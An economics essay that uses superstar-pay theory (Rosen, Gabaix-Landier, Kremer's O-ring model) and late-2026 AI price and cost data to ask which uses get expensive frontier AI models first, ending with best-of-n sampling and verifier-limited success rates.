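# Convex returns to rare talent and where costly frontier AI gets used first

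## The question and why the strongest AI is expensive to run

Returns to talent are convex when each further step in ability raises reward by more than the last, so that the best performers earn disproportionately more than the merely good. Economists know the pattern mainly from human careers, where it helps explain the pay of stars (the superstar effect). The same issue arises for buyers of artificial intelligence (AI), because the most capable models can cost many times more to run than ordinary ones but give only slightly better answers. It is an open question whether convex returns predict which uses get these models first.

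Suppose a tenant can have one AI model check a lease for five cents, or pay five dollars for a better model that is one percentage point more likely to catch a costly mistake. If the mistake would cost $200, the improvement is worth $2 on average, so the tenant should stay with the cheap model. For a company about to sign a merger agreement, where a similar mistake could cost $10 million, the same improvement is worth $100,000 on average, so the company would gladly pay 100 times more for the better model.

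High stakes are one reason to pay for the strongest AI, and convex returns are another. When returns are linear, each extra point of quality adds the same value, so if going from 80 to 85 on some scale is worth $100, going from 90 to 95 is too. When returns are convex, later points add more. Going from 90 to 95 might be worth $1,000, and going from 95 to 100 might be worth $10,000, as in a race for a patent in which the runner-up gets nothing. Convex returns can turn a modest spread of ability into a heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, in which a few very large values make up much of the total, as they do in book sales but not in adult heights. Luck can also produce a heavy tail, so a heavy tail alone does not prove that returns are convex.

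A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, released or not. Running one takes compute, or computing power, which people measure in chip-hours, operations or electrical power. Developers use compute once to train a model and again every time somebody uses it. The inference cost is the cost of running a trained model on a task. The first users are often the developer's own staff. Internal deployment is an AI company's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rolled out its GPT-6 Astra model internally weeks before the public launch in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*.

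### What drives up the cost of running a model

Companies sell AI by the token, a small unit of text that is often part of a word. OpenAI works out a bill by applying a rate to each kind of token and adding the results. Leaving aside discounts for text that the system has recently processed, a job that takes *n* separate runs costs:

*n* × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

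Each way of getting better answers raises at least one of these terms.

Model size affects the price per token. Chips produce each token by doing arithmetic with the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and a larger model generally needs more of that arithmetic. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that parameter counts grew 4,000-fold over the previous seven years, while the number of tokens that models generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Engineers found very large savings in the same period, so total cost rose by much less than the product of those two figures.

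Most of the growth in tokens comes from longer reasoning. Since late 2024 developers have made heavy use of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at practice problems. Models trained this way write out long chains of working before they answer, and the customer pays for the working. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the effect of the training from the effect of the extra length. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model from Anthropic, with the older model it probably grew out of. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it used, then read off what it would have scored with only as many tokens as the older model. The improvement at that equal length is due to training, and the rest comes from longer reasoning.

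On MATH level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, training added 6 percentage points and reasoning up to 30 times as long added 28. The gains were 9 and 15 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, and 4 and 45 points on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier. These figures come from one pair of models from one company, and Ord had to assume which older model was the right comparison, so the exact split between training and reasoning deserves little weight. The more important result is that scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the token count, so each equal gain required multiplying the tokens by the same factor. On MATH level 5, each doubling of the reasoning added a little under 6 points.

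Cost is therefore convex too. A buyer whose reward climbs as steeply as the cost has reason to keep spending, while one whose reward rises linearly will soon reach a point where the next gain costs more than it brings in.

Buyers can also pay for many attempts at once. If a model solves a problem one time in five, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 89% of the time, at ten times the cost. This only helps buyers who can tell which attempt succeeded. Teams of agents (models that act on their own over many steps) multiply the cost in a similar way, but each agent does a different part of the job. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the company's most capable generally available model as able to run engineering work for days and to coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand.

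Faster output also costs more. Chips run most cheaply when they process many customers' requests together, and speeding up each customer's output usually means processing fewer requests at once. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast.

### Prices in late 2026

Prices for text from the same company now vary widely. The table gives standard rates unless it names another service. The OpenAI prices come from *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list as of November 2026, and the Claude prices come from Anthropic's page for the model.

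| Model and service | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, half-price "Flex" service | $0.05 | $0.25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | $16 | $80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, "Ultrafast" service | $24 | $120 |

On that same Flex service, GPT-6 Astra, the September model, costs $5 and $25, exactly 100 times as much as Luna. The price of Ultrafast will rise from three to six times the standard rate in March 2027. OpenAI takes 40% off the standard GPT-6.2 Astra rate for eligible work if customers allow it up to eight hours to finish.

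Suppose a job requires a model to read 200,000 tokens and write 50,000. At these rates, it costs about 2 cents on Luna, 90 cents on Sol and $3.60 on GPT-6.2 Astra. If Astra writes 30 times as much, the cost rises to $61.60. Running ten attempts in parallel raises it to $616, and using Ultrafast service for all ten raises it to $1,848. That is roughly 500 times the original Astra cost and more than 80,000 times the Luna cost. Each of these options is available to buy, though few buyers would combine them all.

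Token prices are a poor guide to what a finished task costs, because models differ in how many tokens they use. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same standard rates. Yet Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) says OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher at 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Fable's score leaves out nine tasks on which a weaker fallback model replaced it. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found a smaller gap in September. GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the firm's general index at about 40% of the cost per task, and on its coding index at about 60%.

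Artificial Analysis put the cost of a task from the general index at $0.82 with GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting and $0.51 with the weaker Claude Sonnet 5. At those settings, the cost gap between a strong model and a middling one is small. Costs differ by large multiples when a buyer wants the best result a model can give.

### Does the high cost last?

Ord argues that gains from longer reasoning have to be paid for at every use. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, so the cost per customer falls as sales grow. The cost of inference doesn't fall this way, because an answer that takes 30 times the tokens takes that many for every customer. Ord's earlier *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes the consequences for buyers. A user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on everything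 else. People with more money can therefore get better answers, which was hardly possible when everyone used the same chatbot for about a dollar a day. The first AI to match people at some job might even cost more than their wages.

In his December essay, Ord looked for signs of this in data from METR, a research organisation that measures the "time horizons" of AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly rate, and compared that with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer. At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour. They cost far more when pushed to their limits. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, and it would fail half of them.

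Those figures are probably too high. Ord acknowledges that METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of an older, expensive model. His method also divides a spending limit by the time horizon, and a limit high enough for the longest tasks a model sometimes solves will exceed what it spends on a typical one. The flattening of the curves is better supported, since every AI model in the chart gained less and less from extra spending while the human line stayed nearly straight. METR has since tried to measure the spending level at which human labour becomes better value than AI. In a test that The Decoder reported in August 2026, six models tried to speed up an already highly optimised program, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. METR's estimates of that level ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.

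Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). The group accepts that using a new model can be expensive but doubts that it stays so, because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, software and chips improve, and models learn to reason more briefly. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December for the same score, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to roughly fivefold in a year.

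Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of "very roughly" five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that requires a $50,000 run today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. At the slower rate, it would still cost $2,000 after two years. Epoch AI also cautions that very small models may never manage some kinds of work, and that models that imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and to look better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

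A second disagreement is about whether more training could replace the extra inference. Ord used an OpenAI chart to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers that estimate shaky because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis and training methods have probably improved since.

The two positions are compatible on the main point. Ord describes the best performance available at a given moment, while Epoch AI describes the price of a performance level that already exists. Ord himself expects that buyers would have to wait for the cost of a new capability to fall. The length of that wait is still disputed, and it affects how much sooner the highest-paying buyers can use a capability. If the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor *r* each year, a buyer willing to pay *m* times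 as much as another can have it log *m* / log *r* years sooner. With Epoch AI's range for *r*, a buyer willing to pay 100 times more can have it two to three years sooner, and one willing to pay double can have it four or five months sooner.

Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that the lead can be much shorter. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, matched September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That is a nearly sevenfold drop in ten weeks. At that rate, even a 100-fold price difference would disappear in about six months. But one comparison between two product lines is weak evidence of a trend, and the match was incomplete. Sol scored 3 points below its own predecessor on the firm's coding index, mostly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about code.

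Meanwhile, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on the general index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher still. List prices for the strongest models have also fallen during 2026. Fable 5 launched in June at $10 and $50 per million tokens, which Anthropic noted was less than half the price of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, and Fable 5.2 is a fifth cheaper than Fable 5. But buyers still pay a large premium for the best model over the second best. Newsroom America reports that Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, at about a fifth of the cost.

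The question of first use is therefore who pays the premium for each new step in capability during the months or years before its price falls. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* already divides customers this way, recommending Astra for the "hardest projects" and Sol for "everyday work". If convex returns determine who pays, each new frontier model should be used first for work in which a slightly better result is worth far more than a good one, including AI research inside the companies that build the models. Work in which a good answer is almost as useful as the best one should get the same capability later, once its price has fallen.

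## How small differences in ability become large differences in pay

The economist Sherwin Rosen published the first formal model of the superstar effect in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). In his model, small differences in ability become large differences in pay when one person's work affects many people or a lot of money, and buyers can't make up for lower quality with greater quantity.

Recorded music meets both conditions. A singer in a theatre can serve a few hundred people a night, which leaves plenty of work for other singers. A recording costs almost nothing to copy, so the best singer can serve everyone who likes her kind of music. A listener who prefers her gets little from two albums by a slightly worse singer. Economists call this imperfect substitution, because one seller's product can only partly replace another's.

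Revenue is convex in talent because a better performer can charge more for each copy and also sell more copies. If a performer who is 10% better can charge 10% more and sell 10% more, her revenue is 21% higher. If one who is twice as good can charge twice as much and sell twice as many, her revenue is four times as high. Perri (2012) explains in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* that revenue rises even more steeply in Rosen's model, which also assumes that demand rises more than in proportion to quality and that better performers have lower costs for each extra copy.

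Pay varies more in jobs with wide reach. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) compares pay at the 90th percentile with median pay in several US occupations. The ratio is 4.2 for actors and 1.4 for truck drivers. But acting and truck driving differ in many other ways, so the spread of television is a better test of the effect of reach. In the 1940s, American television stations broadcast live shows to their own areas. A new station gave local entertainers a much larger audience without making them any more talented.

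*Superstars and Mediocrities* (Autor 2026), a set of lecture slides, reports a study by the economist Felix Koenig of how television affected entertainers' pay. A local station multiplied the potential audience of the largest local show by about 4.5. It raised pay at the 99th percentile of entertainers by much less, about 15%, and roughly doubled the share of entertainers among the top 1% of US earners.

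### Matching the best people to the biggest jobs

Rosen's explanation depends on cheap copies, so it doesn't fit chief executives, who can run only one company at a time. Economists instead use assignment models, which determine who gets which job and at what wage. Michael Sattinger showed in the 1970s that earnings can be far more unequal than ability even in a perfectly competitive market. This happens when people differ in which jobs they do comparatively well and a firm can't replace one able worker with several less able ones. Pay then depends on which job people have as well as on how able they are.

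In *The Difference That CEOs Make*, Marko Terviö (2008) applied the idea to CEOs. In his model, output equals the manager's ability multiplied by the size of the firm, so total output is highest when the best manager runs the largest firm, the second-best runs the second-largest, and so on. The pay gap between two managers next to each other in the ranking equals the extra output the better one would produce at the firm choosing between them. The top manager's pay is the lowest-ranked manager's wage plus all the pay gaps in between. Terviö estimated ability from actual pay and market values. He found that CEO pay varied mostly because firms varied, and that the implied differences in ability were small and made little difference to shareholders.

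Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), give the fullest version of the argument. They rank companies from largest to smallest and managers from most to least talented, so that number 1 is at the top of each list. They use these symbols:

- S(n) is the size of company n, which they measure by the market value of its debt and equity.
- T(m) is the talent of manager m.
- w(m) is that manager's pay.
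- C is the strength of the effect of talent on a company's value.
- γ (gamma) describes how that effect changes with company size. If γ is 1, a manager adds the same percentage to the value of a company of any size.

Manager m adds C·S(n)^γ·T(m) to the value of company n and costs w(m). The company therefore chooses m to maximise:

C·S(n)^γ·T(m) − w(m)

At the best choice of manager, a small change in the manager's rank changes the benefit and the cost by the same amount: C·S(n)^γ·T′(m) = w′(m), where the prime means the rate of change with rank.

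The next step is to find out who works where. Take two companies with sizes S₁ > S₂ and two managers with talents T₁ > T₂. Putting the better manager in the larger company, instead of the smaller one, raises total value by C·(S₁^γ − S₂^γ)·(T₁ − T₂), which is always positive. So the larger company outbids the smaller one, and manager n ends up running company n. Replacing m with n gives the pay rule:

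w′(n) = C·S(n)^γ·T′(n)

The left side is the extra pay for a slightly better manager, and the right side is the extra value this manager brings to company n. Both are negative because a higher n means a lower rank. Company size multiplies the talent gap. If γ is 1 and one manager would add 0.1% more value than another, the difference is worth $1 million to a $1 billion company and $100 million to a $100 billion company.

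To calculate pay from this rule, Gabaix and Landier need to know how company size and talent change with rank. From the data, they estimate that a company's size is roughly proportional to 1/n and that γ is about 1. For talent, they use extreme value theory, which describes the top end of almost any standard distribution. The values that fit the pay data imply that talent has a ceiling and that pay is inversely proportional to the square root of a manager's distance from it. Pay is therefore extremely convex near the top, since halving the distance raises pay by 41%, however small the distance already is.

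This calculation gives tiny differences in talent. In the 2004 sample, the 250th-largest US company was worth $25 billion, and median pay among the 500 best-paid CEOs was $8.34 million (both in 2000 dollars). If that company replaced its CEO for a year with the best one in the country, at no extra salary, its value would rise by 0.016%, or about $4 million. But the best CEO would earn 530% more than the CEO ranked 250th, a difference of about $44 million, so the company would lose money on the hire. At a company worth $500 billion, the same 0.016% would be about $80 million, which more than covers the extra pay.

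These gaps are inferred from pay, not measured from how well anyone manages. Boards judge talent from noisy signals such as past performance, and Gabaix and Landier think the spread of true talent is "surely greater" than the spread the market perceives. Measuring talent directly is also hard because, as *Good and Bad CEOs* (2026) points out, companies don't choose managers at random and often change them when other things that affect performance are changing too.

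The model has a mixed record of explaining pay over time. Pay and the value of large US companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat later found that firm value fell 17% and CEO pay fell 28% during the financial crisis, between 2007 and 2009, then rose 19% and 22% over the next two years. But executive pay barely moved between 1936 and 1970, and Gabaix and Landier accept that their model doesn't fit that period without changes. *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?* reports no evidence that pools of executive talent explain the overall rise in pay.

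A few generous employers can also push up pay for everybody, because companies compete for the same people. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if 10% of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of similar size, the pay of all CEOs roughly doubles, even though nobody's ability has changed.

### When one mistake spoils the product

Pay can be convex in skill without a large audience or a giant company. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, considers products that need many tasks, any of which can ruin the result. He took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. Expected output is:

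y = k^α · (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) · n · B

Here n is the number of tasks, k is capital, α describes how strongly output depends on capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. Kremer assumes a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones, as is true of chefs and quarterbacks.

If a product takes ten tasks and the worker on each task preserves 95% of its value, about 60% of the value survives to the end. If each worker preserves 99%, about 90% survives. Leaving capital aside, workers who are 4% better therefore produce 51% more, and competition between firms raises their wages by the same proportion. Capital widens the pay gap because firms give more equipment to people who are less likely to waste it. Wages are then proportional to q^(n/(1 − α)), where q is the share of value each worker preserves, n is the number of tasks and α is capital's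 share of output. With ten tasks and an α of one third, the exponent is 15, and the same 4% edge raises pay by 86%.

Good workers also end up together. The output gained by improving one worker from 95% to 99% is 45% larger when the team's other nine members are at 99% than when they are at 95%. Firms that already have good staff will therefore bid the most for another good worker. Skilled colleagues raise the value of a person's skill much as a large company raises the value of a CEO's.

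In this model, how steeply pay rises with ability depends on the number of tasks and the cost of mistakes, so a firm can justify very high pay even for a product with few buyers. In a version where workers perform the tasks in sequence, the best workers take the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more valuable work. Convexity should be weaker where a firm can cheaply detect a mistake and repeat the task.

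### Stars who are no better, and stars who are much better

The economist Moshe Adler doubts that stars need extra talent. In *Stardom and Talent* (2005), a handbook chapter that restates his 1985 article of the same name, he argues that people enjoy art more when they know more about it. They learn partly from friends and the press, which is easier when the artist is already popular. Listeners might at first choose at random among several equally talented singers. One singer gets a few more fans by luck, new listeners prefer her because she is popular, and her lead keeps growing. Listeners then conclude that her rivals are worse, when they only know the rivals' work less well.

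Adler also doubts that Rosen's model can explain why stars are rich. If copies are cheap and several singers are almost equally good, rivals can undercut the star until she barely covers her costs. He illustrates this with a simplified example from the economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot. Two listeners would each pay up to $1 for artist A and up to $2 for artist B. Without copying, each artist serves one listener, so A earns $1 and B earns $2. Once copying is free, B might try to sell to both listeners at $1.50, but A could then charge 25 cents and win them both. Competition forces B to cut her price to $1 a copy, so she earns $2 from two sales, the same as before.

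That objection is much weaker for CEOs. A rival manager can't take over the whole market by accepting less pay, because each company needs its own manager and each manager can run only one company. The larger company can still outbid the smaller one for the slightly better manager.

In Perri's model, stars are rich because they are much better. Buyers treat different qualities as perfect substitutes, so one unit of quality 5 is worth five units of quality 1, and price is proportional to quality. Each seller's costs rise with output, which stops anyone from serving the whole market, but sellers who can charge more still produce more. In the simplest version, where quality doesn't affect cost, output is also proportional to quality, so revenue rises with the square of quality.

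Perri works through a market with 5 stars and 75 ordinary sellers, in which the stars' quality is five times as high. Each star sells 2.5 units at $5 and each ordinary seller sells half a unit at $1, so a star takes in 25 times as much revenue. The stars are 6.25% of the sellers and receive 62.5% of the revenue. Perri notes that this is close to the US concert market of 1982, when the top 5% of artists took 62%. But in his model, a seller who is 2% better than the rest would take in only about 4% more.

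A 25-fold gap in earnings could therefore come from a fivefold gap in quality, from a tiny gap in quality combined with enormous reach, or from luck among equally able people. We can't tell which from earnings alone.

### The pay of AI researchers

Epoch AI estimates that postdoctoral AI researchers earn about $50,000 a year, while superstars at the leading companies earn over $30 million, or about 600 times as much. The superstars also earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn around $1 million. These are rough estimates, and the figure for superstars comes from news reports.

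Rosen's two conditions seem to hold in AI research. A handful of models serve ChatGPT's almost one billion users, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them at once. Extra researchers are also a poor substitute for better ones, because compute limits how many experiments a company can run. Research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results, therefore matters most.

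Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all find the same two insights. The superstar is only 50% more productive by this count, but if an insight is worth $50 million to the company, the third one could justify tens of millions in extra pay.

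The example depends heavily on the very good researchers all finding the same things. If their hunches differ, two of them might find three or four insights between them, and the company could hire more of them instead of a superstar. Epoch AI acknowledges that researchers differ somewhat and can coordinate what they work on, and that a company with many superstars might gain little from one more.

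Epoch AI warns that a 100-fold gap in pay need not mean a 100-fold gap in ability. This matters for predicting the effects of AI that does the work of AI researchers. If the best researchers were 100 times better, software that matched them might speed up research far more than software that matched an average researcher. If much of the pay gap comes from reach, the difference would be smaller. However, Epoch AI doubts that forecasts of very rapid AI progress depend much on this.

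Several other forces raise the pay of top researchers:

- **Races between companies.** AI companies may be competing for a prize worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, so anything that slightly improves their chances could be worth a lot. Meta allegedly offered packages of $100 million to researchers at OpenAI. Epoch AI compares this with high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to trade a tiny bit faster, with almost no benefit to society.
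- **Trade secrets.** Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. An employer that hires one of them is partly paying for that knowledge, which depends on where the person has worked.
- **Management.** Many of the best-paid researchers lead teams, so their pay also reflects their effect on other people's work. Noam Brown, a well-known OpenAI researcher, recently described himself as a manager.

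A race adds to the superstar effect by making a small edge in ability more valuable. But knowing trade secrets can make one researcher worth far more than another who is equally able.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a University of Chicago working paper by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), provides better pay data. It links publication records to US Census Bureau employment data for 42,000 AI researchers and follows their earnings from 2001 to 2021. It counts people as AI researchers if the field they had published in most was AI or a closely related one. The table shows annual earnings at the 99th percentile, in 2015 dollars.

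| AI researchers | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |

The gap between the two groups grew fivefold, to about $1.5 million a year, while the same gap among scientists in general grew by only 75%. The typical AI researcher in industry gained much less than the best-paid ones. Average pay rose by about 30% for both men and women between the first decade of the data and the second.

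Pay for the top AI researchers began to rise sharply in the early 2010s, when large datasets, faster chips and better methods became available together and technology companies began to invest heavily. The growing value of their work probably explains the rise, since the best researchers are unlikely to have become three times as able, relative to their colleagues, in so short a time. In the pay rule, S(n) rose while the talent gaps, T′(n), may have stayed much the same.

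Akcigit and colleagues also compared AI researchers who left universities for industry with similar researchers who moved from one university to another. Three years later, those who had gone into industry were earning 63% more relative to the comparison group. For scientists in general, the figure was 23%. The AI researchers who left also published 64% fewer papers and obtained 530% more patents.

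The jump in earnings is strong evidence that the employer matters. The method compares each person's earnings before and after the move, so a lasting difference in ability between the two groups can't explain the jump. But part of the extra pay may compensate researchers for having less freedom to publish, and companies may be good at spotting people who are about to do their best work.

The data don't cover the most extreme pay of recent years because they end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains. They also can't show how much of a $1.94 million salary reflects ability, because Akcigit and colleagues measured papers and patents but not the value of the research to the employer.

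### What pay reveals about ability

Pay roughly reflects what an employer expects an edge in ability to be worth. If a company could hire a very good researcher for $1 million but pays $30 million for a star, it presumably expects the star to be worth at least $29 million more. A quality edge of 0.029% would justify the extra pay if the work at stake is worth $100 billion, but the edge would have to be 29% if the work is worth $100 million. An outsider who doesn't know how much the work is worth can't tell from pay alone whether the star is slightly or vastly better. The same is true of a high-priced AI model.

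Knowing the reach of talent isn't enough to explain pay if talent is hard to discover. Autor illustrates this with a simplified film industry based on another of Terviö's models. Each film costs $4 million to make, and the quality of its star is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Nobody knows how good an actor is until their first film comes out and reveals it to everyone.

If newcomers can't pay for a chance to appear, studios must break even on unknown actors, whose average quality is 50, so each point of quality has to sell for $80,000. Studios keep any actor who turns out to be at least average, and the best possible star earns $4 million a film. If newcomers can pay $1.5 million for their first role, studios can afford to try many more of them and keep only those who score 80 or above. The price of a point of quality falls to $50,000, and the best possible star earns $1 million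 a film. Top pay is four times as high in the first case, even though the range of talent is the same in both.

Autor concludes that talent is costly to discover rather than fundamentally scarce. The same may be true in AI research, where large experiments use so much compute that few people get the chance to show they can choose them well. Part of a star researcher's pay may therefore be a premium for a proven record that other, equally able researchers may never have had the chance to build.

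## Which uses can justify an expensive AI

Only one company can employ the best chief executive, but many companies can use the best AI model at the same time if there are enough chips to run it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) bases a model of the labour market on this difference. People can apply their knowledge only in their own working hours, which makes talent scarce. Firms can apply an AI's knowledge on all the available compute at once, so the scarce resource is compute instead.

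Gabaix and Landier asked which company gets the best manager. The equivalent question for AI is which tasks get the compute. In Ide and Talamàs' model, owners of compute rent it to the highest bidder. If several AI systems need about the same amount of compute, firms use only the most capable one. They use a weaker system only if it needs much less.

### A rule for adoption

An expensive model is worth using on a task when:

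reach × value per unit of quality × quality edge > running cost + checking cost

Reach is the number of people, or the amount of money, that one piece of work affects. Value per unit of quality is what an extra point of quality is worth for each person or dollar reached. The quality edge is how much better the model does the task than the next best option, which could be a person or a cheaper model. The checking cost is the time and money needed to find out whether the work is good and safe to use. If the next best option also costs money, the buyer should count only how much more the expensive model costs.

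Under convex returns, an extra point of quality is worth more when the work is already very good, which raises the value per unit of quality in the rule.

When compute is short, a use can pass this test and still not justify the chips it needs. A company should rank its possible uses by net gain per chip-hour and work down the list until the chips run out. The opportunity cost of compute is what the same chips would have earned or achieved in the best use left out. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies the same reasoning to a future in which AI can do every job. Even then, it may be better to leave some jobs to people because the chips would produce more elsewhere.

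Suppose a company is considering two jobs, and each takes 1,000 chip-hours at $2 each. In the first, the model improves the design of a $1 million set of AI experiments. Its compute multiplier is 1.2, meaning a baseline researcher would need 1.2 times as much experimental compute to reach the same result. The company gets $1.2 million worth of results for $1 million, a gain of $200,000. In the second job, the model gives slightly better answers to 10,000 customer support tickets, and each improvement is worth $1.

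| | AI experiments | Support tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Gain before costs | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Checking cost (assumed) | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Running cost at $2 per chip-hour | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Net gain per chip-hour | $178 | $7 |
| Net gain per chip-hour if chips cost $20 an hour | $160 | −$11 |

At $2 an hour, both jobs are worth doing if there are enough chips. If there are only enough for one, they should go to the experiments. At $20 an hour, the support job loses money, but the increase is small compared with the value of the experiments.

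The research figure depends on the size of the budget. The same 1.2-fold multiplier on a $20,000 budget is worth $4,000, which wouldn't cover the cost of checking. The gain is also smaller if the company would have accepted a slightly worse result instead of paying for the extra compute.

A larger support business wouldn't close the gap. Ten million tickets would bring in 1,000 times as much but also take 1,000 times as many chip-hours, so the gain per chip-hour would stay the same. But the model has to find a better way of running experiments only once. If it works equally well on a $1 billion budget, the same 1,000 chip-hours produce a gain of $200 million. Reach therefore matters most when people can reuse the model's output, as a singer's reach grew when people could copy her recordings.

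Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, derive a similar ranking for scarce human geniuses. They place questions along a line, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer, so their work loses value steadily with distance, *d*, and becomes worthless at a distance *q*. Geniuses can answer any question exactly, but their effort costs more the further they go. The two values are:

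- routine worker: 1 − *d*/*q*, or zero beyond *q*
- genius: 1 − *ηd*², where *η* (eta) sets how fast the cost of effort rises

A manager ranks the questions by the difference between these values and assigns geniuses from the top. If *q* is 0.25 and *η* is 2, a genius adds 0.38 at a distance of 0.1, 0.875 at 0.25 and 0.5 at 0.5. A genius therefore adds the most at the distance where routine workers first become useless, so the manager assigns geniuses there before assigning them to the hardest questions.

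If the same holds for AI, buyers should use an expensive model first on problems that are slightly too hard for cheaper models. However, Agrawal and colleagues assume that all questions are equally important and that the manager knows in advance how hard each one is. Real buyers often learn how hard a question is only after a cheaper model has failed. Which problems come first also matters less as the supply of AI geniuses grows. When that supply is practically unlimited, AI geniuses handle nearly all the questions, and human geniuses keep only the ones furthest from existing knowledge.

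### When many attempts can replace a better model

A model that falls short of the best people can increase output, but it can't replace them when compute limits how many ideas a company can test. More output is valuable when there is plenty of ordinary work to do, but a cheap model can often do that work too. An expensive run is hard to justify in either case.

An expensive AI is easier to justify if the company can check attempts cheaply and keep the best one. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023) that he expected companies to run weaker AIs thousands of times to equal one human worker. They would use majority votes and searches to make up for each AI's weaknesses.

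Suppose the quality of a model's attempts follows a normal distribution. The best of 10 attempts will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the model's average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. If a star's usual work is 2.5 standard deviations better than the model's average attempt, the company can match it with about 100 attempts.

The best result improves more slowly as the number of attempts grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses the standard result that the maximum of *n* normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln *n*) when *n* is large. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds about 0.7 standard deviations and costs ten times as much, so the extra attempts mainly suit buyers with convex returns.

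All of this requires a reliable check. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the answers its checker accepts. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of ending up with a right answer after *n* attempts is:

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ)

The second part approaches 1 as attempts increase, so the chance of success can't exceed *a*/*s*, the share of accepted answers that are right. If a model is right 10% of the time and its checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, then *a* is 0.09, *s* is 0.135 and the ceiling is 67%.

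| Attempts | Success with a perfect check | Success with the imperfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 67% |

After 100 attempts, this buyer should spend money on improving the checker. Halving its false acceptances would raise the ceiling to 80%, while another 900 attempts would achieve nothing.

The ceiling is lowest on hard problems, where extra attempts look most attractive. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the same checker limits success to 15%, because most of the answers it accepts are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in practice when human experts re-examined answers that had passed an automatic check. The share of false positives was higher on problems where the model had needed more attempts to pass.

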